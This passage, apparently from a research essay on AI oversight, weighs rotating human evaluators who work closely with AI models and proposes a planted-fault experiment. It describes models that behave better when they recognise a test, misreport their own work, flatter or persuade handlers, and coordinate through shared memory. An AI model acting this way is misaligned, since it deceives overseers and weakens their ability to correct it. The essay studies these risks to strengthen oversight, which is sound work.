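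Handlers still remember earlier sessions after an AI's memory is cleared. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness grew just as fast when the AI kept nothing from one day to the next. Kirk and colleagues found mostly no difference in attachment between versions with and without memory, although people with the memory version saw the AI as slightly more of a friend. Clearing memory therefore looks like a poor remedy for attachment.

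Restricting the AI's memory may do more to limit what it can use against a handler. Akbulut and colleagues found that when the AI remembered earlier conversations, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster over the five days. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that memory gives a system more information to use. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* recommends against large memory banks shared across a government, because copies of a model could use them to coordinate.

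Deletion has its own drawback when a system has been working on a long project, because the system would have to start again or rely on notes. Those notes can restore much of what the company deleted. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have it summarize their preferences, so that the new chatbot could continue where the old one had left off.

### New versions of a model

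AI companies may replace a model within months, so a two-year limit might never require anyone to rotate. Replacing a model ends contact with it, much as rotation does, but people can remain attached to it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users campaigned for its return and got it back. In the discussion of abramdemski's post, some people blame the model's flattery, while others reply that users had lost something they valued. Evaluators with similar feelings might judge the new model too harshly.

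A new version of an AI system may resemble the old one closely enough for a handler's trust to carry over. A limit on the handler's time with the system would then have to include time spent with every model in the same family.

### A complete record

A conversation with an AI system can leave a full transcript, whereas an ambassador's private talk with a foreign minister may leave only the ambassador's own account. A second evaluator can therefore see exactly what the first one saw, which makes a successor check much easier, provided that someone independent compares their conclusions. A company could run this check without waiting for a handover by sending a random sample of transcripts to another evaluator every week.

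The second evaluator could also send the first evaluator's questions to a saved copy of the model and vary the wording, to test whether it still gives a reassuring answer. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they fed participants' old messages to a chatbot with different instructions to see how often it would bring up basic income.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents produce more text than people can review, and that an agent's account of its work may not match what it did. Reviewers therefore need the record of the agent's actions as well as the transcripts. The same arguments that persuaded the person in the conversation may also persuade reviewers, since the persuasion in these experiments worked through text. Asking reviewers to check specific claims against the record of actions would be safer than asking whether they find the model convincing.

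### What an experienced evaluator knows

Few people know a new model's habits well, such as the kinds of question that lead it to agree too readily, and rotation takes those people away from it. The loss is greater because current models can often recognize a test and may behave better during one. Abramdemski suggests that recent models may seem less manipulative partly for this reason. A newcomer who runs an obvious test may record good behavior and stop there, while someone who has watched the model in ordinary use is more likely to notice that it behaves differently when tested.

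In the invented example, suppose this problem lowers an evaluator's first-year skill from 0.50 to 0.30, while willingness stays at 0.66 throughout. The average for one-year terms falls from 0.33 to 0.20, while the average for five-year terms falls only from 0.49 to 0.46.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of tenure directly by assigning evaluators at random to long or short stays. One design would use 120 trained reviewers and six models:

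1. Sixty reviewers each stay with one model for a year, ten per model. The other 60 change models every two months, in different orders, so that each model always has ten recent arrivals.
2. The companies keep the six models unchanged for the year. For half the reviewers in each group, they clear the model's memory after every session.
3. Each month the researchers plant ten known faults in every reviewer's work, such as a false statement that a program passed its tests. They instruct the model to defend half of these faults if the reviewer asks about them.
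4. Reviewers note every doubt in a private log that their employer never sees, and then write an official report.

The log makes it possible to separate skill from willingness:

share of faults reported = (faults noticed / faults planted) × (noticed faults reported / faults noticed).

The first fraction measures skill, and the second measures willingness. The log is imperfect because a reviewer whom the model has fully convinced may never write down a doubt. Comparing the faults the model defended with those it did not would reveal some of this influence.

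The main comparison, made in the last two months, is between reviewers who have worked with a model for almost a year and those who have just started working with it. A time limit would be justified if the long-stay reviewers noticed more faults but reported fewer overall. If both groups overlooked the defended faults from the first week, the influence would be fast and rotation would only waste experience. A gradual decline in both groups would point to fatigue from working with any AI, and Mitchell and colleagues' periods of unassisted work would be a better remedy for that than rotation.

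With 20 planted faults per reviewer in those two months, the experiment would probably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points in the share reported. This assumes reviewers report about 75 percent of faults and their underlying rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A pilot with 40 reviewers could detect a difference of about 12 points. There are too few embedded evaluators for either version, so most participants would have to be software testers or other professionals with some training in evaluation.

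Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can become less useful once people try to score well on it. Reviewers might learn to look for the faults planted to test them and neglect real ones. The researchers could model the planted faults on mistakes from real use, and keep individual scores out of decisions about pay and promotion.
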